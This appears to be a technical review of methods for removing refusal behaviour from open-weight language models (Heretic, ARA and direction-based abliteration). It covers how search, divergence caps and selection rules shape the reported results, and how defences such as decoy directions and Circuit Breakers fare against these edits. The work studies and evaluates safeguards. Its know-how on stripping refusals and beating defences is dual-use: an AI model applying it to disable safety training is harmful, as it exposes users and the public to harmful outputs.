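Most losses were small. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the scores of the 42 main edited models changed by −4.2 to +0.9 percentage points, and Young treats differences of one or two points on a benchmark as noise. But an average can hide a large loss on one benchmark. OLMo-2-32B had the 4.2-point average drop after an edit with ARA, the main optimisation-based method, and its score fell by 13.2 points on MBPP but by only 0.2 on grade-school mathematics.

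The two largest losses came from a control experiment outside the 42 main edits. Young had adjusted a direction-based method to account for how four of the models process their activations, and the adjusted version removed more refusal from all four. But Gemma-4-31B lost an average of 21.4 points and OLMo-2-32B lost an average of 8.1, even though both edits were within the divergence cap.

The damage to Gemma-4-31B was very uneven. Its HumanEval score fell by 53.0 points, from 92.7% to about 40%, and its MBPP score fell by 33.6. It lost about 10 points on each of MMLU-Pro and IFEval. Judging from the average, its score on grade-school mathematics changed by less than one point. That benchmark had shown the worst damage in 2025, but anyone who relied on it here would have concluded that the edit was harmless.

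For both of these models, full-sequence divergence was higher, as it should be, after the adjusted edit than after the ordinary version of the same method. But it is only a rough guide to lost ability, as three of the ARA edits show.

| Model edited with ARA | Full-sequence divergence (nats per token) | Average capability change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.279 | −2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.161 | +0.2 |
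| OLMo-2-32B | 0.055 | −4.2 |

OLMo-2-32B diverged from its original a fifth as much as Gemma-4-31B did but lost about twice as much capability. Young also tested eight models made by other people, four of which refused less than the study's own best edit of the same model. These four had higher full-sequence divergences than the study's edits (0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060), but their average capability was within one point of the original's. A large divergence can consist mostly of harmless changes in wording or the intended loss of refusals, so measuring divergence cannot replace testing capability.

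Even so, Heretic's edit may well have done the least damage to Gemma 3 12B, as Weidmann infers from the table. The divergences there differ by a factor of more than six, a much wider range than the cap allowed in the 2026 study. Running the same benchmarks on all three versions would settle this more directly than any measure of divergence.

### Changed decisions on ordinary tasks

Benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, so they are less useful for detecting changes in a model's judgement when nobody knows the right answer. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for such changes with a task close to guesswork. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether the share price would rise or fall over the following week.

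Fafuła tested the original versions of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B alongside abliterated versions by huihui-ai. With 60 companies, 18 weeks and five samples of each decision, the four models made 21,600 bets. The original models never refused the task, so an edit that only removed refusals should have made no difference.

The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 16.0. The edited Qwen did so 7.4 points more often, with an interval of 5.0 to 9.7. Fafuła had registered this prediction before collecting the data. A rising market cannot explain the difference, because both models in each pair received the same evidence and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell.

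The extra optimism did not reflect better forecasting, since none of the four models showed any skill at trading. It also did not look like a general breakdown. All four models always produced output in the required format, and the two Qwen models did equally well on every instruction-following check. The edited Gemma did worse than the original on one check. When asked what would change its mind, it named a specific price or level 85% of the time, compared with 95% for the original.

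Both edited models also used fewer words of doubt when the task required them to criticise their own decisions. Qwen's stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109, while Gemma's fell by 0.008. Fafuła argues that the edit therefore doesn't simply remove a model's inhibitions, because both models should then have become more confident.

That argument relies heavily on a very small change in Gemma. Another possibility is that refusal partly expresses a more general caution, and that removing refusal weakens that caution. More optimistic bets and fewer words of doubt would both be consistent with this. Fafuła proposes to test for such a link inside the models but has not yet done so.

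First-token KL divergence would almost certainly miss the change in betting, because the models had to reply with a structured record that opens with the same bracket whichever way they bet. Full-sequence divergence would include the bet but average it with all the other tokens in a much longer reply.

The experiment covers one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, and both edits came from one publisher whose exact procedure is not fully public. Factors other than the edit can also easily distort a comparison. The edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła noticed the problem, discarded that model's results and collected them again with the correct template.

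### Biases that survive the edit

An edit can also leave in place something that users expected it to remove. Some people choose "uncensored" versions of Chinese models hoping for answers free of political censorship. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested this hope by putting questions about Taiwan to the original and abliterated versions of two models, Bolt (from the American company NVIDIA) and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

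The models judged pairs of statements, one matching what Ko describes as the constitutional and governing reality of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the other giving the position of the People's Republic of China (PRC). A model scored +1 if it always affirmed the first and rejected the second, and −1 if it did the reverse. Ko presented the Chinese-language statements in both the traditional characters used in Taiwan and the simplified characters used in the PRC. Only the characters changed, so a consistent model would score the same on both.

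On statements about sovereignty, the original Bolt scored +0.58 in traditional characters and +0.05 in simplified ones, a gap of 0.53. After abliteration the gap was 0.51. Qwen's gap was 0.29 before abliteration and 0.35 after. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced a gap of no more than 0.02, so neither model had general difficulty with simplified characters.

The original Qwen model refused 23 of 27 prompts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the abliterated version refused none. The abliterated model's scores on Taiwan and Tiananmen also moved away from the PRC position, by 0.25 to 0.38 depending on the language and script. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the PRC, with a probability of 0.77 in traditional characters, 0.98 in simplified characters and 0.80 in English. Removing the refusals exposed some of the model's political leanings but did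 not make it neutral.

Bolt, by contrast, became more likely to say yes to both sides. When Ko asked in traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, the probability of a yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51. When the question was whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, it rose from 0.42 to 0.60. Fafuła had suggested that the optimistic bets might be one sign of a more general agreeableness. Bolt's answers are consistent with that, but Qwen's are not, because the edited version said yes less often to statements of the PRC position.

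These results come from only two pairs of models, all heavily compressed. The Qwen comparison is also less controlled than the Bolt one, because the edited Qwen file stores 89 of its 144 altered weight matrices at higher precision than the original does. Some of Qwen's shift could therefore come from the difference in precision rather than the removal of refusals.

The divergence objective rewards an edit for reproducing the original model's behaviour, including its faults, so a bias that survives editing is not a failure of the objective. If the harmless prompts had covered Taiwan, the objective would have penalised an edit that corrected the model's bias on that subject.

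The objective should discourage changes like Bolt's new tendency to say yes, and a yes-or-no answer does appear in the first token. The shift from 0.22 to 0.51 is a divergence of about 0.18 on that question. But if the question were one of 100 prompts and the model's other answers stayed the same, the shift would add less than 0.002 to the average.

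## How the search trades the two measures and picks one model

A search that scores 100 candidate edits will rarely find one with both the fewest refusals and the lowest divergence, because edits that remove more refusals tend to change the rest of the model more. Someone therefore has to decide how much divergence to accept for fewer refusals. That decision can determine which model people download and which method ranks highest when researchers compare several.

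### How the search proposes new trials

Heretic defines each candidate edit by a set of adjustable numbers. A small adjustment often leaves the refusal count unchanged, and a slightly larger one can make it jump by several replies, so the optimiser has no formula for which way to adjust the numbers. It has to learn from the scores of earlier trials.

In Young's 2026 study, each search began with 30 random trials. The other 70 came from a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), a general method mostly used to tune the training of machine-learning models. TPE divides the finished trials into a good group and a poor group, then estimates the density of good trials, ℓ(x), and of poor trials, g(x), around each possible combination of settings x. It draws candidates from the regions where good trials are common and runs the one with the highest ratio ℓ(x)/g(x).

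A baker could choose an oven temperature in the same way. Suppose the good loaves baked at 215, 220 and 230 °C, and the poor ones at 170, 190, 240 and 250 °C. Good loaves are most common relative to poor ones at around 220 °C, so the baker tries the next loaf near that temperature. Each loaf also counts a little towards nearby temperatures, so the baker can make sensible guesses about untried ones.

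Heretic gives each trial two scores, so its trials have no single order from best to worst. TPE therefore fills the good group with trials on or near the Pareto front, the set of trials that no other trial equals or beats on both measures.

It is unclear how much the guided trials add to the random ones. For the eight larger models in Young's study, the selected trial came from the random phase in 7 of 24 searches (29%) with direction-based methods and in 1 of 8 with ARA. If guided trials were no better than random ones, about 30% of the selected trials would come from the random phase, which is the first 30 trials. The comparison is rough because there were few searches and many shared the same random starting trials. Some searches might also have gained from running longer, since 8 of the study's 42 main searches were still finding better eligible trials after the 75th.

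### Three meanings of "KL penalty"

People often say that a tool like Heretic limits damage to the model with a "KL penalty". The phrase can mean a weighted sum, a cap or a choice from the Pareto front, and these methods can select different models.

A weighted sum combines the two measures into one score, which the search tries to make as low as possible:

score = refusals/100 + λ × divergence

The weight λ sets how much divergence counts relative to refusals. With λ = 1, an extra 0.01 of divergence counts against a trial as much as one extra refusal in 100, and with λ = 0.5 it counts half as much. The table applies both weights to three invented trials.

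| Trial | Refusals out of 100 | Divergence | Score with λ = 0.5 | Score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.12 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| B | 5 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.140 |
| C | 8 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

Trial A wins with λ = 0.5 and trial C with λ = 1. Trial B cannot win with any weight, because it beats A only if λ is above 0.67 and beats C only if λ is below 0.6.

A graph of refusals against divergence shows why. A straight line from A to C passes through 4.9 refusals at B's divergence of 0.09, so B, with 5 refusals, lies just above it. A weighted sum can never select a point above that line, even if the point is on the Pareto front. If B had refused 4 prompts instead of 5, the weighted sum would have selected it for every λ between 0.33 and 0.8.

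One selection rule is to cap the divergence and choose the trial with the fewest refusals among those within the cap. A cap of 0.1 rules out A, so B is selected. Within the cap, divergence only breaks ties, so a trial with 4 refusals and a divergence of 0.099 would beat one with 5 refusals and a divergence of 0.01.

The third approach keeps the whole Pareto front and lets a person choose a model from it. A, B and C are all on the front, but a fourth trial with 9 refusals and a divergence of 0.05 would not be, because C is better on both measures. The person can compare several models and read their replies before deciding, but two people may release different models from the same search. Readers can't tell how many models the person tried or why they chose the one they did.

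Heretic's search minimises refusals and divergence as separate objectives, without weighting one against the other, and normally lets the user choose from the trials on the Pareto front. When it runs unattended, it exports the trial with the fewest refusals by default, whatever the divergence. In one of Young's searches, which used a single-direction edit on Gemma-4-31B, every trial with zero refusals had a divergence above 8, so the unattended default would have exported one of those trials. If the original model had been certain of its first token, a divergence of 8 would mean that the edited model gave that token a probability of about 0.03%.

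### Refusals removed per unit of divergence

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, combined the two measures by dividing the number of refusals removed by the divergence. Petrov studied how the choice of harmless comparison prompts affects the refusal direction, and used this ratio to compare edits to different layers of a 2-billion-parameter model.

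The ratio of refusals removed to divergence doesn't show how many refusals remain. Suppose the original model refused all 100 prompts. The three invented trials then have ratios of about 808, 1,056 and 2,300, so C ranks first. But an edit that removed only 10 refusals, at a divergence of 0.002, would have a ratio of 5,000 and rank above all three, even though the model would still refuse 90% of the prompts. The ratio favours edits that do very little, because dividing by a tiny divergence gives a very large number.

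Petrov avoids this problem by tabulating the ratio only for the six edits that removed every refusal. All six therefore have the same numerator, and the ratio ranks them exactly as their divergences do. It runs from 222 to 2,358, which looks like a large difference in effectiveness but reflects only divergences of 0.0456 and 0.0047. (The highest printed ratios are about a tenth larger than the printed divergences imply.)

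The numerator is also uncertain, since the test used only 10 harmful prompts. Zero refusals in 10 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 28% by the Wilson formula. Petrov's ratios can't be compared with numbers from Heretic, because Petrov measured divergence over 50 tokens instead of one.

### The selection rule in Young's study

The Heretic edits that Young reported in 2025 varied so widely in divergence that a lower refusal count could simply reflect the search having accepted a larger change to the model. In the 2026 study, Young applied the same rule to every search, choosing the trial with the fewest refusals on the development prompts from those with a first-token KL divergence of at most 0.1. Ties were broken by lower divergence, then by earlier trial.

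A fixed rule stops a researcher from favouring a method by choosing its trial more carefully, but it does not make the methods equal in every other respect. In 15 of the 24 direction-based searches on the larger models, and in all 8 ARA searches, some trial above the cap had fewer refusals than the selected one. In a typical search of this kind, the cap raised the selected trial's refusal count by more than 20. In four other direction-based searches, no trial exceeded the cap, so it made no difference.

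The cap applies after the search ends, so most of the edits a search tries can turn out to be ineligible. Only 10 of the 100 trials in the Gemma-4-31B search described above met the cap. Other searches had 100 eligible trials, which gave them many more chances of a low count.

With a cap on divergence, a small measurement difference can also change which model is selected, even though models don't change abruptly at the cap. One selected edit of Gemma-2-27B had a divergence of 0.0991 during the search, just under the cap of 0.1, but its exported version measured 0.1036. Had the search used the second figure, it would have rejected that trial, which had 74 refusals, and selected one with 87.

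### ARA's inner objective

In a direction-based method, the numbers the optimiser proposes completely determine the edit, but in ARA they define a second, smaller optimisation problem that the tool has to solve before it can score the trial.

ARA aims to move outputs for harmful prompts towards those for harmless ones and to leave outputs for harmless prompts unchanged, two aims covered in the first section. It also aims to push outputs for harmful prompts away from their original positions.

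The inner objective is a weighted sum of these aims, so "penalty" is accurate here in its ordinary sense. The outer search tries different balances between the aims, and the inner fit finds the change to the model's weights that best achieves each balance. Unlike the refusal count, the inner objective changes smoothly as the model's weights change, so the tool can calculate which way to adjust them and needs only a few steps. Even so, a 100-trial search took a median of 81 minutes with ARA, compared with 18 minutes with a direction-based method on the same kind of processor.

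The inner objective compares internal outputs. It does not include either of the scores used to select a model, which are the count of refusal phrases and the divergence measured at the first token of a reply. An edit can therefore fit the inner objective well and still score badly on refusals or divergence, so the outer search has to find which balances lead to good scores. The inner fit and the outer scores use different prompts drawn from the same collections, so an edit that suits peculiarities of those collections could do well on both.

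### How the cap changes the winner

Young recorded every trial, so the same rule can be applied with other caps. The next table does this for Qwen3.8-27B. Each number is the refusal count, out of 100 development prompts, for the trial the rule would select.

| Method | Cap of 0.05 | Cap of 0.1 | Cap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of one direction | 53 | 47 | 37 |
| Removal of one direction, preserving the size of the weights (MPOA) | 43 | 25 | 25 |
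| Removal of several directions (SOM) | 34 | 27 | 27 |
| ARA | 98 | 63 | 21 |

A different method does best in each column. ARA is the worst of the four under the two stricter caps and the best under the loosest. A researcher who tested only one cap could therefore report that ARA barely works on this model or that it works better than the other three, depending on the cap.

The winner also changed with the cap for three of the other seven larger models. Another three each had one outright winner at all three caps. For the last model, ARA tied for first place at the strictest cap and won at the other two. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. On OLMo-2-32B, for example, ARA lost first place at a cap of 0.1 with 34 refusals to the winner's 32. The drop from 63 to 21 on Qwen3.8-27B is much harder to dismiss, although it comes from a single search and a different seed might have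 changed the result.

All of these comparisons use phrase counts on the development prompts. Young exported and tested only the trials selected with a cap of 0.1, so nobody knows whether the reversals would also appear on held-out prompts. Even at 0.1, the methods ranked differently on the two sets of prompts for Qwen3.8-27B. ARA had the most refusals of the four methods on the development prompts, but on the held-out prompts the plain single-direction edit had the most, at 74.3% compared with 40.4% for ARA, according to WildGuard. MPOA came first on both sets.

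Young mentions a companion paper on this question, *The Selection Rule Can Reverse LLM Abliteration Tool Comparisons*. It covers two generations of Heretic, another tool, OBLITERATUS, and models released by others, all within the Qwen2.5 family. Young listed it as "in preparation" in November 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The conclusion in its title is about comparisons between whole tools, which is more than the development counts can support.

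### Why the best of many scores looks too good

The trial with the lowest refusal count has that count partly because its edit is good and partly by luck. Suppose 20 edited models each have a true refusal rate of 10%. If each is scored on 100 prompts, the counts will scatter around 10, and the lowest will be about 5 on average. Releasing the model with that count and reporting it as the result would understate the model's refusal rate by about half.

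This calculation treats the 20 scores as independent. In a real search, every trial uses the same prompts, and similar edits tend to fail on the same ones, so the exaggeration is probably smaller. It should still grow with the number of different edits the search tries.

One sign of this selection bias appeared when Young scored 46 of the finished models again on the same development prompts. The refusal count rose for 27 models, fell for 10 and stayed the same for 9, with a median rise of one. Scores chosen for being low should drift upwards like this when measured again. But because the prompts were the same, the check could detect only luck that varies between measurements, such as a borderline reply that changes on different hardware. It could not detect an edit that happened to suit those 100 prompts.

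Across the 42 main edited models, the rank correlation between the development count and the refusal rate on held-out prompts was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.87. The development count is a fairly good guide to which models refuse a lot and which refuse little. Much of that agreement could come from large differences between models, such as the gap between an edit that hardly worked and one that removed nearly all refusals.

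The refusal count on the development prompts was less reliable for choosing the best method for a particular model. Young compared the methods in 12 cases, each with one model and one seed. The method with the fewest refusals on the development prompts also had the lowest refusal rate on held-out prompts in only 7 of them. Random guessing would have been right in about 3, since each case had four or five methods to choose from.

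The size of the selection bias is harder to establish because the development and held-out tests differ in difficulty and in how they identify refusals. Held-out refusal rates were lower than the development counts in 32 of the 42 models, although selection bias alone would be expected to make them higher. The original models refused 93 to 100 of the development prompts but only 56% to 90% of the held-out ones, which include many requests that are less obviously harmful. The ARA edit of Gemma-4-31B had 28 refusals on the development prompts. On the held-out prompts, its refusal rate was 22.3% with phrase matching and 0.6% with WildGuard, so most of the difference for that model came from the change of scoring method.

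Isolating the bias would require a second set of prompts of the same kind and difficulty, scored with the same phrase list. Young also suggests having a judge label the replies from trials the rule did not select. That would show how often the search would have picked a different model if the replies had been scored by the judge instead of the phrase list.

### Searching for other changes

TPE and the Pareto front are not specific to refusal. If a developer replaces the refusal count with another score, the same search will look for edits that lower that score while keeping the divergence low. One target in the community fork of Heretic is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

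The new score would need the same scrutiny as the refusal count. Suppose a developer measured sycophancy by counting replies that contain "Great question" or "You're absolutely right". The search could select a model that drops these phrases but still agrees when a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The divergence measure could also penalise the change the developer wants. If the original model often opens its replies to harmless prompts with a compliment, removing the compliments will change the first token and worsen the divergence score.

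## What a result says about a model's resistance to refusal removal

When an edited model still refuses many harmful requests, its safeguards may be strong, or the edit may have been poor. In Young's 2026 study, the unedited Olmo-3.1-32B refused 84% of the harmful test prompts. One edit reduced this to 65% and another to 11%, while a version someone else had published refused 0.7%. An auditor who saw only the 65% result would probably conclude that the model's refusals were hard to remove.

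### Residual refusal

Young measures resistance by residual refusal, the share of held-out harmful prompts that a model still refuses after editing. This share depends on the model and on the whole procedure, which in the 2026 study consisted of one editing method, a search of 100 trials, a cap of 0.1 on first-token KL divergence, the study's selection rule and the WildGuard judge.

A model that refuses more often than another before editing can refuse far less often afterward. The original Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the prompts, but only 0.6% after an ARA edit. The original Mistral-Small-2409 refused 55.7%, and still refused 32.8% after the simplest direction-based edit. Gemma's refusals were therefore easier to remove, at least with the method that worked best on it.

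Residual refusal also does not show what a stronger attempt could achieve. If one edit leaves a usable model that refuses 14% of the prompts, the lowest refusal rate that anyone could reach is 14% or less:

lowest attainable refusal ≤ residual refusal

The refusal rate that remains after a model is edited is an upper limit on the lowest rate a determined attempt could reach. Comparing these limits for two models does not show which is harder to edit. If the remaining rates are 14% for one model and 4% for another, the lowest attainable rates might be 1% and 3% respectively, which would make the second model harder to edit.

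### The test of newer models

Weidmann, who developed both ARA and Heretic, claims that direction-based edits increasingly fail on the newest models but that ARA still works. This is plausible, because newer safety training might spread refusal over more directions or more parts of a model. But an edit could also fail on a newer model for reasons unrelated to safety training. The model's architecture might reintroduce part of the removed direction, or its later layers might compensate for the change.

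Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. The models in four pairs have between 22 and 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth, a Qwen pair, have 7 and 4 billion. Each newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Every model went through the same search with three direction-based methods and with ARA. The small pair also went through it with a fourth direction-based method, J-space, which looks for the refusal direction in a different internal representation. Each selected model then wrote one greedy reply to each of 972 harmful prompts, 772 from four public test sets and 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. Reasoning modes were turned off, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

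Young predicted that every method would leave more refusal in the newer model of each pair, and that ARA would lose less of its effectiveness than the direction-based methods. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused, with the older model first.

| Pair | Unedited | Plain removal of one direction | MPOA | SOM | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 → 89.9 | 47.4 → 74.3 | 3.9 → 14.0 | 42.7 → 38.0 | 6.1 → 40.4 |
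| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 → 89.3 | 73.8 → 90.1 | 45.2 → 40.4 | 65.2 → 67.8 | 26.6 → 0.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 → 84.1 | 33.5 → 68.3 | 3.6 → 65.0 | 27.3 → 41.7 | 13.3 → 10.8 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7 → 73.6 | 32.8 → 28.5 | 6.9 → 4.0 | 3.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 → 88.5 | 20.6 → 54.6 | 13.8 → 18.0 | 12.2 → 21.9 | 4.7 → 18.9 |

The next table gives the percentage-point change from the older model to the newer one. The direction-based column is an average across methods, including J-space for the small pair.

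| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based average | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Small Qwen | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Refusals were not consistently harder to remove from the newer models. None of the four larger pairs had higher residual refusal in the newer model under every method. The small pair did, but its increase under ARA disappeared when the searches were run a second time.

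Some of the increases may also arise because the newer models refused more before editing. The newer of the two larger Qwen models refused 13.1 points more than the older one before editing and 10.7 points more after direction-based edits, so there is little sign that its refusals were harder to remove. In the Mistral pair, the newer model refused 17.9 points more before editing, but the edits reduced both models' refusal rates to about the same level. The OLMo models had almost the same refusal rate before editing but very different rates afterwards.

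The OLMo pair fits Weidmann's claim best, since direction-based edits became much less effective on the newer model and ARA did not. Gemma gives the claim weaker support. The larger Qwen pair counts against it, because ARA lost more effectiveness than the direction-based methods did. However, each comparison relies on a single ARA run per model. Another public ARA-edited version of Qwen3.8-27B, made with the same default settings, refused 26.4% of the prompts, compared with 40.4% for the one in the study.

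### Which changes exceed run-to-run variation

A search makes random choices, so two searches on the same model can produce edits that leave different amounts of refusal. Young repeated the searches on the small pair with a second seed and estimated that residual refusal has a standard deviation of 9.2 points from run to run. Young ran only one search for each larger model and method, so had to assume that this estimate also applies to the larger models.

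A change under ARA is the difference between two runs, so its standard deviation is 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, and its 95% interval extends about 25 points either way. For each larger pair, the direction-based change is an average over three methods, so its standard deviation is smaller, at 9.2 × √(2/3), or about 7.5 points, and its 95% interval extends about 15 points either way.

On this basis, the OLMo increase of 36.9 points (interval 22.1 to 51.7) is well beyond run-to-run variation. The ARA changes for Qwen and Gemma and the direction-based increase in the small pair also exceed that variation, although Gemma's ARA interval of −51.6 to −0.5 only just excludes zero.

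But the calculation assumes that residual refusal varies equally at every level, which is doubtful. A model that refuses 1% of the prompts has little room to vary downwards, while one that refuses 40% can move a long way in either direction. Young therefore tried a second model of the variation, which treats it as constant on the log-odds scale. For a refusal rate p, written as a proportion, the standard deviation is then approximately

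0.83 × p(1 − p)

This gives a standard deviation of about 4 points at a refusal rate of 5%, and about 21 points at 50%. The Qwen increase under ARA ends at 40.4%, where the standard deviation is about 20 points, so its interval widens to roughly 40 points either way and includes zero. Gemma's decrease starts at 26.6%, and its interval also widens to include zero. The OLMo increase is larger and is an average over six runs. Its interval widens to roughly 27 points either way but still excludes zero.

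Only the OLMo increase under direction-based edits passes under both models of the variation, which fit the repeated searches about equally well. It passes at the best estimate of the variation, but at the upper end of the plausible range it would not pass under the second model either.

Other checks support the OLMo result. The study's second judge, Qwen3Guard, gives a similar result of 32.3 points. The architecture of the OLMo models can let part of a removed direction survive, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result. When Young adjusted MPOA to account for it, the newer model still refused 57.0 points more than the older one, compared with 61.4 points before the adjustment.

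The cause of the difference between the two larger models is unknown. Young mentions one possible explanation. In other researchers' experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, more varied openings to refusals made removing a single direction less effective. Nobody has checked whether this explains the difference.

### Gemma and the malicious-code prompts

Gemma's increase of 4.7 points under direction-based edits came entirely from the malicious-code prompts. On those prompts, residual refusal was 49.3 points higher in the newer model, while on the public test sets it was 6.8 points lower. The code prompts made up 20.6% of the test, so the overall change was

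0.206 × 49.3 + 0.794 × (−6.8) = +4.8

which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. If code prompts had made up less than about 12% of the test, the same edited models would have shown a decrease.

The unedited Gemma models differed in a similar way. The newer model's refusal rate was 27.0 percentage points higher on the code prompts and 5.7 points lower on the public prompts. Google may have made the newer model more cautious specifically about malicious code. An auditor interested in cyberattacks could reasonably call the newer model more resistant to direction-based edits, but the evidence does not support that conclusion for harmful requests in general.

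The choice of prompts matters less for the OLMo pair. Its increase was 45.2 points on the public sets and 4.8 points on the code prompts, where there was little refusal left to compare.

### Why a failed edit does not prove a safeguard

The plain direction-based edit did not reduce Gemma-4-31B's refusals on the held-out prompts. The edited model refused 90.1% of them, compared with 89.3% for the original. No trial in the search reduced refusals on the development prompts below 98% without a divergence of at least 3, 30 times the cap.

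MPOA reduced refusal in the same model to 40.4%, and ARA reduced it to 0.6%, so this failure is evidence of a poor fit between one method and one model, not strong evidence of a safeguard. The exported ARA model had a divergence of 0.107, just over the cap, but such a small excess is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 90 points. Similar methods have failed on Gemma 3, and other researchers have blamed a few unusually large activations that distort the estimated direction. Young did not test that explanation, and notes that Gemma-2-27B has similar features but the edit did not fail on it in the same way.

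The failed edit also affects the average for the Gemma pair. Without it, the direction-based change would be −1.1 points instead of +4.7.

Someone who wants a model to stop refusing can try several methods and keep the best result, so averages across methods can make a model look safer than it is. In the OLMo pair, the lowest residual refusal was 3.6% for the older model and 10.8% for the newer one. The increase of 36.9 points shrinks to 7.2 points when the comparison uses the most effective method for each model. In the Gemma pair, the lowest residual refusal was 26.6% for the older model and 0.6% for the newer one, which makes the newer model look much less resistant.

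Some public releases by other people refused less than Young's best edit of the same model, so even these figures can be far too high. The table shows two of these releases.

| Model | Unedited | Best edit in the study | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0% | 1.4% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 10.8% | 0.7% |

The makers of the public releases were not bound by Young's cap or search budget, so this is not a fair comparison of methods. It is still good evidence about the models' safeguards. Both releases kept almost all of the original models' capability, so their low refusal rates did not come from damaging the models.

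The public releases also weaken the case that Qwen3.8-27B is more resistant than its predecessor. The study's best edits left a refusal rate of 3.9% in the older model and 14.0% in the newer one, but one public release of the newer model has a rate of 1.4%. Young acknowledges that nobody has checked whether the study's ranking of the models would stay the same under stronger attempts to remove refusals.

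### Defences against direction-based edits

Researchers have tried to make refusal harder to remove, but a defence that survives one kind of edit may fail against another.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that abliteration works because most refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in one direction. They trained models to write longer refusals that gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical explanation. The training data paired 4,289 harmful prompts with these refusals and included 5,711 ordinary examples to keep the models useful.

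The researchers then estimated a new refusal direction from each defended model, removed that single direction, and asked 550 harmful questions. The three defended models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of them. Edited versions of the same models without the defence refused 13.6% to 20.7%. The edit also did more damage to the defended models. In the defended Llama-2 7B, the share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 89.1%, and the score on the MMLU exam questions from 46.4% to 41.8%.

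This effect is large, but it was measured on only three models, each with at most 7 billion parameters, and with one kind of edit. Using a phrase list to count refusals could also give the wrong result. Extended refusals give an overview of the topic before the explicit refusal, so a search of only the first 100 tokens might miss the refusal and make the edit appear to have succeeded.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that interferes with the estimate of the refusal direction. It changes a few of the model's weights so that harmful prompts produce a large extra signal, the decoy, at right angles to the refusal direction. Someone who compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts then finds mostly the decoy.

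Suppose the true refusal signal has size 1 and the decoy has size 10. The estimated direction points along their sum, which has length √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. Its overlap with the true refusal direction is 1/10.05, or about 0.1. Removing the estimated direction therefore removes only about 0.1², or 1%, of the refusal signal.

Muhamed and colleagues tested their defence and several others on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Four of the others (LAT, ReFAT, Circuit Breakers and RepBend) require retraining the model, while adding the decoys takes about two minutes on one graphics processor. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the edited model complied with, averaged over three judges.

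| Defence | Standard removal of refusal directions | Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Decoy directions | 1.8% | 18.0% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% |

All five defences look strong in the first column, but LAT and ReFAT gave almost no protection against Heretic. The ReFAT result is an especially useful warning because ReFAT's training simulates the removal of refusal directions. Even before anyone edited it, the LAT model answered only 20.8% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

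The Heretic test is demanding for the defender, since each figure is the highest compliance rate from 200 trials. When the attacker adapted to the defence over several rounds, compliance reached 65% with the decoys, 58% with RepBend and 75% with Circuit Breakers. The decoy figures of 18% and 65% come from different versions of the defence, since the adaptive test used more varied decoys. The Heretic test used direction-based edits. Young recommends also testing such defences against optimisation-based removal, because a defence that corrupts the estimated direction may not work against an attacker who does not estimate one.

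*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) describes a related defence with smaller gains. The defence replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to recognise them. After abliteration, refusal scores were 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it on Llama-3-8B, and 14.70 points higher on Gemma-2-9B. However, the rate of harmful outputs on Gemma was about the same with or without the defence, so the extra refusals did not clearly make the model safer.

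### Defences built for a different attack

Several other defences aim to stop people from fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested whether these also withstand abliteration. On Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, abliteration succeeded on 99% of harmful requests. With four of the defences, it succeeded on 79% (Vaccine), 83% (TAR), 87% (RepNoise) and 98% (SEAM).

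Kuo and colleagues argue that the defences rest on the mistaken assumption that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour. A pretrained model already contains much of the relevant knowledge, and abliteration only has to stop it from refusing. TAR, which was designed to resist fine-tuning, reduced the success of that attack from 76.6% to 50.4% but left the model highly vulnerable to abliteration. It also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

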